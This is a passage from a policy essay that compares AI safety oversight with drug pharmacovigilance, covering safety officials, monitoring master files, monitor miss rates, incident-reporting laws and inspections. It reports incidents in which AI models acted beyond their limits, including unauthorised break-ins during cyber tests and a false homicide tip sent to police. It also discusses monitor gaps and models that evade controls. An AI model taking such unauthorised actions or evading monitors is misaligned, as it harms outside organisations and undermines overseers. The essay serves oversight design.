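Some insiders doubt that another formal rule would help much. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that the problem was the company's culture. He thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

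Robinson's criticism counts against an official who only writes reports, because a company in a hurry can publish the report and still launch on time. An official with the power to postpone the launch could at least give staff more time, but might soon lose the job if they used that power often.

### The minimum powers

An accountable safety official would first need a secure post. After OpenAI's reorganisations, outsiders could not easily tell who was responsible for safety, and a drug company can replace its qualified person without publishing a reason. An AI developer should therefore have to register one official and a deputy with a public authority, and explain any change. The board should have to approve a dismissal, so that a chief executive could not act alone to remove the official after a disagreement.

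The official would also need access to usage logs, complaints and incident records wherever the developer or its contractors keep them. An official who could see only the safety team's files would miss a backlog like Roche's, which built up in an insurance programme.

In an emergency, a safety official would need more than influence. The qualified person has no veto over sales, and Anthropic's policy does not settle disagreements between its officer and its chief executive. A law could let the official postpone a release or restrict a released model for a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the chief executive or the board overruled the decision in writing. The developer would have to send the authority a copy. The time limit would prevent an overcautious official from blocking a useful model indefinitely.

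Like a qualified person, the official should be free to contact the authority without the company's permission. This freedom matters most in disputes about judgement, which whistleblower law may not cover. The official should also give the authority a written opinion before the developer weakens its safety framework. Outsiders could have learned from such an opinion in February 2026 whether Anthropic's officer thought the new pause commitments were strong enough.

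A qualified person can ask for more staff but usually cannot hire them, so a separate rule should require an AI developer to answer its safety official's requests for staff and equipment in writing and keep the answers for inspectors. Any personal penalty should depend on what the official knew and had the power to change. An official who asked for ten engineers to investigate a backlog of incidents and received two should not be liable for the delay, but one who never asked might be.

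## A master file for an AI developer: records, incidents and a worked case

An accountable safety official would need an up-to-date description of a developer's monitoring to oversee it. Drug companies must write one, called the master file, but no law requires AI developers to do the same. Developers produce several related documents, but most describe a model or a policy. These often show how dangerous the developer thinks a model is, but not whether anyone at the company would notice if it started causing harm.

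### The drug file, item by item

Most parts of the drug file have an AI counterpart, though some fit better than others.

| Drug master file | AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified person's CV, duties and deputy | The same details for the accountable safety official | Good |
| Medicines covered, with countries | Models and versions in service, with the instructions and filters around each | Good for models the developer runs itself |
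| Worldwide list of sources of reports | Usage logs, complaints, staff use and tests, with a note of what nobody monitors | Partial, because some customers' use leaves no log |
| Computer systems and their tests | Detection tools and the share of incidents each one misses | Good, but harder to measure |
| Handling of individual reports | Incident intake: who receives, grades and passes on a report | Partial, because definitions differ |
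| Weighing of benefits and risks | Decisions to release, restrict or withdraw a model | Good |
| Subcontracts | Contracts with cloud companies, outside evaluators and firms that handle complaints | Good |
| Punctuality of reports | Days from event to detection, and from detection to report | Good |
| Major and critical deviations | The same | Good, with the same grading problem |
| Logbook | Log of changes to models, filters and monitors | Good, but with far more entries |
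| Monitoring of EudraVigilance | No public database of comparable scope | None |
| Follow-up of any medicine sold | Use of openly released weights | None |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see, count or stop this use. It can watch public forums, offer a form for reporting problems and study modified copies published by others, but these methods reveal only what people choose to disclose. For such models, the file should state that the developer does not monitor use, so that readers don't take a lack of reports as evidence that the model is causing no harm.

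### What the developer can see

Between March and May, a chatbot might run on two models and a dozen sets of instructions under the same name. If a user complains that it recommended a dangerous dose on 20 May, the developer has to find out which model and instructions it was using that day.

The file also needs an entry for each route by which people use the models. A hypothetical developer's entries might look like this:

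| Route | What the developer keeps | Automated monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chatbot | Conversations, for 30 days | All |
| Direct access for businesses | Prompts and answers, for 30 days, unless the contract forbids storage | All, but only at the moment of use where the contract forbids storage |
| Access through a cloud company | Number of requests | None by the developer; the cloud company runs its own |
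| Staff use and internal tests | Full transcripts, for two years | 90% |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | None |

An official who read this table would ask about the missing 10% of internal tests, and about what the cloud company looks for.

A reasonable objection to demanding fuller monitoring is that more strangers could read private conversations. The file itself need not contain any conversations, because it describes how the monitoring works. A developer can also decide for privacy reasons not to store a customer's prompts, as long as it records the gap. Incident reports can leave out names, much as a side-effect report needs only a patient's age or sex.

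Privacy is harder to protect when an inspector checks that the monitoring works, because someone has to read real transcripts. Inspectors could start with internal tests, which contain little personal information, and read users' conversations only in small samples with the names removed. They would then learn less about harms that occur mainly in private conversations, such as bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis.

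### How much the monitors miss

The file should give each detection tool's miss rate, the share of known incidents the tool fails to flag. A developer can measure this by planting test cases among ordinary transcripts. If it plants 200 cases and the tool flags 184, the miss rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%. The figure holds only for incidents that resemble the planted ones.

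A detection tool can find incidents only in the records it scans. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, staff found another set from tests with internet access that the scan had not covered, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

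Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A method that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and staff already knew about these four when they designed the search. If staff read a random sample of 30,000 of the other 472 million transcripts and found no incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000, which would still allow about 47,000 incidents. Planted cases are more informative for rare events.

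A file that lists miss rates and gaps would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model without being caught. AI developers also face a risk from the models themselves, which drug companies do not. Some models work inside the developer's own systems, where they could read an unprotected file, and a copy that got into training data could teach a later model which of its actions nobody monitors.

The developer could keep the general description in the main text and put the sensitive figures in an annex, which inspectors would read on site on a computer without a network connection. This would restrict access more than the drug rules do, since they let an authority obtain a copy of the whole file within seven days. It would also make the annex harder to update and to compare with other developers' files, but leaving the figures out would remove the most useful part of the file.

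### Reports from partners

All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet. If the file recorded who had checked each partner's test environment, and when, the official could have seen that a check was missing or out of date. A list of contractors alone would not have prevented the mistake.

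In another case, the outside organisation ran the tests itself. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time.

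When an outside evaluator holds the records, the developer depends on the evaluator to report what happened. Contracts with evaluators and cloud companies should therefore set a deadline for reporting incidents, require the partner to keep transcripts for a fixed period, and name the person who receives the report. EU drug law has required similar clauses in contracts for safety work since February 2026. A government body such as AISI might not accept all of them, since it needs to be free to publish findings that embarrass the developer.

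Incident staff also need to know what counts as a report. An AI version of the drug rules' four-part test could require a harmful or unauthorised action, an identifiable model, an affected person or organisation, and a source the developer can check, such as its own log. People outside the company will often not identify the model in their reports. A patient can read a medicine's name on the box, but someone who receives a false message may not know that an AI model wrote it.

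### Decisions, deviations and changes

After a serious incident, someone decides whether to keep the model in service. The file should list where that decision is recorded. The record should include the evidence, the name of the person who decided and any written disagreement from the safety official. Without it, an inspector cannot tell whether the company knowingly accepted a risk or never considered it.

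The file would also list deviations. For example, an engineer might switch off a monitor during a software update and forget to turn it back on for nine hours. The developer would have the same incentive as a drug company to grade this as minor. A law could limit its discretion by automatically classing some events as major, such as any gap of more than an hour in the monitoring of models with internet access. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer and inspectors could both check whether it had been applied.

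A file written by hand would quickly go out of date at a company that changes its filters every week. Drug companies put the lists that change most often in an annex, and an AI developer could go further by having its software write the annex. Each time an engineer changed a model, filter or monitor, the software would record the date, the engineer's name, and the old and new versions. Staff would revise the main text only when a procedure changed.

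An inspector could test such a log by choosing a past date and asking the developer to reconstruct what was in service. If the developer could not do this for a day three months earlier, it probably could not investigate a complaint from that day either.

### What developers already have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

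- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and sets deadlines for developers that have signed it.

California's SB 53 uses a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The category also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or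 monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
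| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The code also requires a developer to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it, or has good reason to suspect it. A developer with weak monitoring can therefore meet every deadline because it learns of very few incidents.

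The other documents that developers have to produce contain only limited information about monitoring:

| Document | Main subject | What it covers on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Policy | A high-level account of how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks, including after release |
| EU model report | One model | Evidence that the model's risks are acceptable |
| EU serious incident report | One event | The cause, the response and any connected near misses |
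| SB 53 framework | Policy | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| SB 53 transparency report | One model | Little beyond a summary of risk assessments |
| SB 53 summary of internal use | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Depends on the developer |

The EU code comes closest to the drug rules. It expects developers to monitor models after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. But a developer can describe its methods in general terms, without listing every route by which people use its models or giving a miss rate for each monitoring tool. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but not to provide figures on how well the process works.

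Updates are also less frequent than changes to the models. Signatories of the code should normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if the case for accepting the risks has weakened materially. California requires a developer to review its framework once a year.

Developers may object that more documentation would expose trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A master file would pose less risk because the public would not see it, and because it needs to explain how a developer looks for incidents, not how it trained the model. Anthropic's preparations to share transcripts with METR show that a developer can let selected outsiders see sensitive records. Anthropic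 also published a transcript from one of its cybersecurity incidents so that other researchers could study it.

### Proposals for adverse event reporting

Several researchers want governments to collect reports of AI incidents much as they collect reports of drug side effects. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compare 11 existing reporting systems, mostly American, for medicines, vaccines, aviation, vehicles, cybersecurity and AI. They argue that a reporting system for AI incidents would have to specify which events count, what a report contains, who must report and by when, who sees the information, and what penalties and protections apply.

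Gailmard and colleagues mainly recommend requiring AI developers to report only a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. They worry that a broader duty would overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. Users and businesses that build on the models could report voluntarily, and voluntary reports would also cover less severe harms. The agency would regularly review the definition of events that must be reported and widen it if necessary.

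To encourage honest reports, the proposal would protect a developer from punitive enforcement if it reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. The proposal follows an American aviation scheme, run by NASA, that takes confidential reports of near misses and publishes them without names. Such protection could be too generous if it also covered the weak monitoring that let the incident happen, so a law would need to treat the monitoring separately from the incident.

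A narrow definition makes it harder for a regulator to judge monitoring because it leaves out near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they can show that a monitor is failing before anyone is hurt. If developers report them only by choice, the regulator will learn most about the developers that look hardest and are most willing to admit what they find.

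A count of incidents, like a count of side effects, is also hard to interpret without data on use, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. AI developers rarely publish such data broken down by type of use.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link information on how businesses integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. If a model gave dangerous medical advice, for example, an authority could learn which health apps use the model, how many people ask them about doses, and whether the harmful answers come mainly from one app. If one app produced most of them, the fault might lie in that app's instructions, and restricting the model everywhere would be a mistake.

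Linked data would be more useful than a list of incidents, but also more expensive and more intrusive, because many companies would have to share information about their customers. An authority could limit the intrusion by collecting totals for each app instead of individual conversations. Even then, a developer could appear to have few incidents because it does not look for them, and the authority would need something like the master file to find that out.

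### A false tip to the police

A real case from 2026 shows how important detection is. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. In an automated test, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police page about a killing, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

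The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

A filter marked the email about the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and ended the test that day. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tests it considered less risky until last.

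Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October and says the company shared the finding once it had completed its technical review. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

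The incident does not seem to meet the definitions in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since it caused no death or injury and was far from catastrophic. It probably falls outside the EU definition too. Anthropic still published it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, but that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

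Under drug-style rules, the tip would have qualified as a report on 28 September, because Anthropic knew what the unauthorised action was, which model took it and which organisation it affected, and had a log it could check. Whether the case was serious is debatable. Nobody acted on the tip, but a false witness in a homicide case could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. Suppose staff graded the case as serious and had 15 days to report it. The table compares the 15-day rule with one that also requires the developer to check, within seven days, every test in which a model can send information to outside websites.

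| Step | What happened | 15-day reporting rule alone | With a 7-day detection standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends the tip | 18 July | 18 July | 18 July |
| Anthropic finds it | 28 September | 28 September | By 25 July |
| Report due | No deadline applied | 13 October | By 9 August |
| Police learn of it | 7 or 8 October | By 13 October | By 9 August |

Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline with five or six days to spare. A stricter deadline of 72 hours, as in the RAISE Act, would have brought the news forward to 1 October, still 75 days after the tip. The detection standard would have saved at least 59 days, provided that the check worked.

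If the law instead started the deadline when the developer's computers recorded an event, the report would have been due on 2 August. But this rule would treat a company as knowing everything in hundreds of millions of transcripts, and would make almost any undetected incident a reporting violation. Drug law does not go that far, since its deadline starts when someone working for the company receives the information. A detection standard is fairer because a developer that searches reasonably has complied, even if the search misses something.

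The check might also have failed. The model had not clearly broken its instructions, so a tool that checked only for broken instructions could have passed the transcript. A tool that flagged every submitted form would probably have caught it, so an inspector would need to know what each tool checks for as well as how often it runs. They could also have asked before July why Anthropic put a test with access to live websites near the bottom of its list. Its staff may have had a good reason, since cybersecurity tests had already led to break-ins.

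Earlier detection might have prevented other mistakes. Novaknown relays press reports that Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had found the police tip by 25 July, it might have restricted form submissions everywhere before August, though the visa applications may have come from a different test with separate instructions.

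The nine or ten days between discovery and notification are a separate problem. Drug companies report a case once they have the minimum information, without waiting for a full technical review, and send details later. Novaknown points out that Anthropic was sure enough on 28 September to shut down the test. But a drug-style report goes to a regulator, and here the police most needed to know. A law could require the developer to warn an affected organisation within, say, three days and allow more time for a full account to the authority.

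The police could not have reported the incident either, because nothing on the form showed that an AI model had filled it in. Developers could make such reports easier by having their test agents identify themselves and give a contact address to every website they visit. A police officer who found a strange tip in July could then have written to Anthropic.

The tip would be awkward to classify in a master file. It was arguably not a deviation, because the test's written instructions did not forbid submitting forms. But the instructions were inadequate, so the official should treat the case as an incident that calls for a corrective and preventive action plan. The plan would include better instructions, a check on every test with live internet access, and a search for similar cases.

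Anthropic has done some of this. It built tools that, in staff tests, blocked all the cases in its October report, and it turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another tool that watches for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia test involved neither behavior, because the model had permission to use the internet and was filling in an ordinary form.

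Blocking the known cases is a minimum, because engineers who have read about a failure can design a tool to stop it. An inspector following the drug rules would want objective evidence that the repair works before Anthropic restores internet access. Anthropic could ask people who did not build the tools to plant a few hundred new cases, including kinds that no instruction forbids, and record in the file how many got past the tools.

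## Who could inspect an AI developer

No public authority has a clear right to send inspectors into Anthropic's offices to collect that evidence, the way the MHRA could at a drug company. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models itself. California and New York mainly receive reports, and the British and American AI institutes test what developers agree to share.

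### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand technical documents and other information from any developer of general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models. Under Article 93, the office can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

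The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding documents or refusing access to a model. In the drug system, the maximum fine for obstructing a Commission investigation is only a tenth of the maximum for the breach itself, so a company with a lot to hide might pay less by obstructing than by cooperating.

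The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for source code, model weights and the systems that host the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the officials' activity. The developer might therefore not know which weaknesses the officials were testing for, whereas a drug company's staff usually know which files an inspector has opened.

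These rules cover the model more than the company. They do not authorise officials to enter premises or interview staff, which is how medicines inspectors learn much of what they know. An evaluation might show that a model gives dangerous advice about nerve agents, but not that the team reading incident reports has a six-week backlog. Officials could use Article 91 to ask how large the backlog is, but they would receive the developer's own count.

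Other EU rules go further. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The Commission used that act in January 2026 to open an investigation into X over its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over applications, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced visits. But they are for enforcing the rules on applications, such as those on labelling and banned practices, so the office probably could not use them to examine how a developer monitors its models.

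The office must also wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### How the office has used its powers

The office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

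The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a separate set for selected developers of the most advanced models. These requests covered cybersecurity, outside evaluators' access, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A medicines inspector would ask similar questions about audits and side-effect reports.

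The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

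In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

So far the office has done something like a for-cause inspection by letter. Letters are a weak way to count incidents because a developer can report only the ones it has found. An official with access to Anthropic's records could have asked whether the company's first search, which missed a fourth break-in, had covered every set of transcripts.

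The companies may also argue that the act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the office can act on incidents that happened during tests. But people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches other organisations' systems is arguably a real-world test, even if the developer did not intend it. The companies' argument would be weaker still for a model already on sale, such as the Claude Haiku 4.5 that sent the false tip to Philadelphia police. If the office cannot act on incidents during tests, it could inspect how a developer monitors its customers but not the tests in which this year's most serious known incidents occurred.

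### State authorities and AI institutes

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million. New York's amended RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so these penalties would matter mainly for the publicity. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million.

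The attorneys general of both states can subpoena records when they investigate a suspected violation, but neither law establishes a programme of routine visits. New York's RAISE Act creates an AI office that would be well suited to run one, because it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers regularly.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely largely on agreements with developers. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such cooperation is flexible but depends on goodwill, and that the companies that share the most may not be typical. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, many more than the AI Office's safety unit, but it has no general right to test a model if the developer refuses.

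| | Medicines inspectors | EU AI Office | California and New York | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Routine programme or a specific concern | Requests at any time; evaluations if answers fall short or to investigate a systemic risk | Regular reports; investigations of suspected violations | Agreement with the developer |
| Notice | Usually weeks, sometimes none | Deadline set in each request | Depends on the investigation | Agreed in advance |
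| Staff and live systems | Interviews, premises and databases | Models, code, weights and hosting systems, but no right to interviews | No routine access | Whatever the developer provides |
| Graded findings | Critical, major or minor | None | None | No common scale |
| Follow-up | Repair plan and possible return visit | Binding commitments, required measures or fines | Civil penalties | Left to the developer |
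| Publication | Mostly totals and unnamed examples | No regular schedule for findings | Annual summaries | Some test reports |

The AI Office can see more of the product than a medicines inspector can, but much less of the company. It also has no routine of grading findings, asking for repair plans and making return visits. It could adopt much of this without a new law. For example, it could grade the weaknesses it finds in developers' answers and ask for a corrective and preventive action plan for each serious one. A right to interview staff would probably need legislation.

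### Outside reviews so far

Developers have let outsiders look at some of their safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. That October, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

Those reviews examined models or documents. The closest thing to an inspection of a monitoring system was METR's review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported that three weeks of deep access had revealed gaps in the monitoring, after which OpenAI extended its coverage. The review concerned OpenAI's own use of its models, not its customers' use, and it took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

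The review is good evidence that a small team can learn something useful about a developer's monitoring in weeks, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a reluctant company. A developer that invites reviewers can choose the subject and the timing, and is probably more willing than average to hear about its faults. Roche, by contrast, had not invited anyone to examine the insurance programme where its backlog built up.

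Outside reviews also need their own safeguards, as the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed. A public authority that ran its own evaluations would need to meet the containment standards it expected of developers, and someone else would have to check that it did.

### Enough inspectors with the right skills

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36. The two unit figures may come from different dates or ways of counting. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

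These numbers look small compared with those for other kinds of supervision. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

But there are thousands of American banks and only a handful of frontier developers. If there are ten, inspecting each one twice a year would mean 20 inspections, fewer than the MHRA's 32 in 2021/22. If each inspection took five inspectors six weeks, including preparation and the report, the total would be 600 working weeks a year (10 × 2 × 5 × 6), or about 14 full-time inspectors. Quarterly inspections would need about 27. An AI authority could therefore visit every frontier developer often enough to check that it had carried out its last repair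 plan, whereas most drug companies can expect to go years between inspections.

The calculation depends on the industry staying concentrated. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations build advanced models, and that businesses which adapt a model can change its risks. An authority could not visit thousands of such businesses twice a year. It would have to choose which ones to inspect based on risk, as medicines regulators do.

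Recruiting even 14 inspectors could be difficult. They would need to understand detection tools and model behaviour, and have the patience to trace one complaint through a company's records. Few people have both, so a team might pair engineers with experienced auditors, some of them from medicines agencies. The engineers would be expensive, judging by the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

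### A standard to inspect against

A medicines inspector can compare what a company does with a detailed guide to good practice. For AI monitoring, the nearest equivalent is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which names methods but rarely sets a level of performance for them. If a developer's monitoring tool misses 8% of the incidents planted to test it, an inspector has no agreed basis for judging whether that is good or bad.

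A deeper problem, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that AI models may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators, by contrast, know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established methods for measuring them. Modified versions of an AI model may also behave so differently that evidence about one version does not apply to another.

This objection applies more strongly to approving models before release than to inspecting how developers monitor them. An inspector does not need to know every possible harm to find that a monitor was off for nine hours or that nobody read a contractor's complaints. The inspector could start with the developer's own description of its system, the equivalent of the pharmacovigilance master file, and check whether it is true.

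A developer judged only against its own description, though, could pass by promising very little. The authority would need to add a few minimum requirements, such as a deadline for checking tests with internet access, and raise them as inspectors learned what good developers could achieve. Findings from the first year or two should probably carry no penalty unless a developer misled the inspectors, because nobody yet knows what a reasonable miss rate is.

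In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties in the EU depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

### Leverage without a licence

AI developers do not need a licence to release a model in the EU, so the AI Office lacks the influence that medicines regulators get from deciding whether to approve a company's next product. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this influence is a large part of why drug regulation works, because companies earn most from their newest medicines.

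Regulators have less influence once a medicine is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A licence therefore does not ensure good monitoring after release.

The EU has given the European Commission a partial substitute. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the AI Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

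Such an order might also harm users less than suspending a medicine would, because a developer can often return its customers to the previous version of a model. Some businesses would have to fix software that depended on the new version. Still, the authority could credibly threaten to remove a version released last week, and because developers release models often, it would rarely wait long for another chance to make such a threat.

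The threat works less well against dangerous behaviour inside the company. An order to stop selling a model in Europe would not end a test on a computer in California, and a developer could forgo European sales for a few months. Inspectors would need the power to stop the test itself, or help from an authority in the state where it took place.

### Staying independent

If an authority inspects ten companies frequently, its inspectors will meet the same staff repeatedly. An inspector may hope to work for a developer one day, or may come to see its problems as its staff do. The risk is higher in AI than in medicines because there are few possible employers. The authority could reduce it by rotating inspectors between developers and barring them for a year or two from joining a company they had inspected, though the bar would put off some good candidates for inspector jobs.

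The EU already checks the independence of outside experts. Under the 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators earn their living from such contracts. If the Commission applied the rule strictly, the only experts left might be ones who had never seen a frontier developer's systems.

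Publishing findings would let outsiders judge whether inspectors were too lenient. The MHRA can describe failings without naming the company because it supervises hundreds of companies. With only ten AI developers, readers would often guess which one was meant. An authority might therefore publish its findings on each developer by name, after a delay and without details of weaknesses that have not been fixed. Developers would dislike this, and some might become less candid with inspectors, but without publication the public would have to trust both the developer and the authority.

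### Keeping up with releases

The MHRA's report and the company's reply can together take ten weeks. By then, a developer that changed a filter every week would have changed it ten times. The Commission's procedure for fines is even slower. The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and about five months after the summer's incidents became public, it had not opened formal proceedings.

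That pace is reasonable for a fine, since a company should have time to prepare its defence, but it is too slow for a repair. Inspectors could tell a developer about a critical failing on the day they found it and require a temporary fix within, say, 72 hours, leaving the full report for later. They could also focus on how the developer controls changes, because that process is likely to outlast any one filter or model.

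Data from developers could give regulators some oversight between visits. The implementing regulation allows for developers to share information with the Commission in real time or close to it, although it does not create a permanent feed. A developer could send daily counts of incidents, failures of its monitors, and transcripts that no tool had scanned. If the share of unscanned transcripts jumped from 2% to 30% in a day, a Commission official could call the developer's accountable safety official the next day. Inspectors would still have to check the numbers because, as with EMA's figures on late reports, they would come from the company being inspected.

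Tips could also lead inspectors to visit quickly. The AI Office now has a confidential tool that people who work with developers can use to report violations, and a separate channel for businesses that build on the developers' models.

### Public inspectors or private auditors

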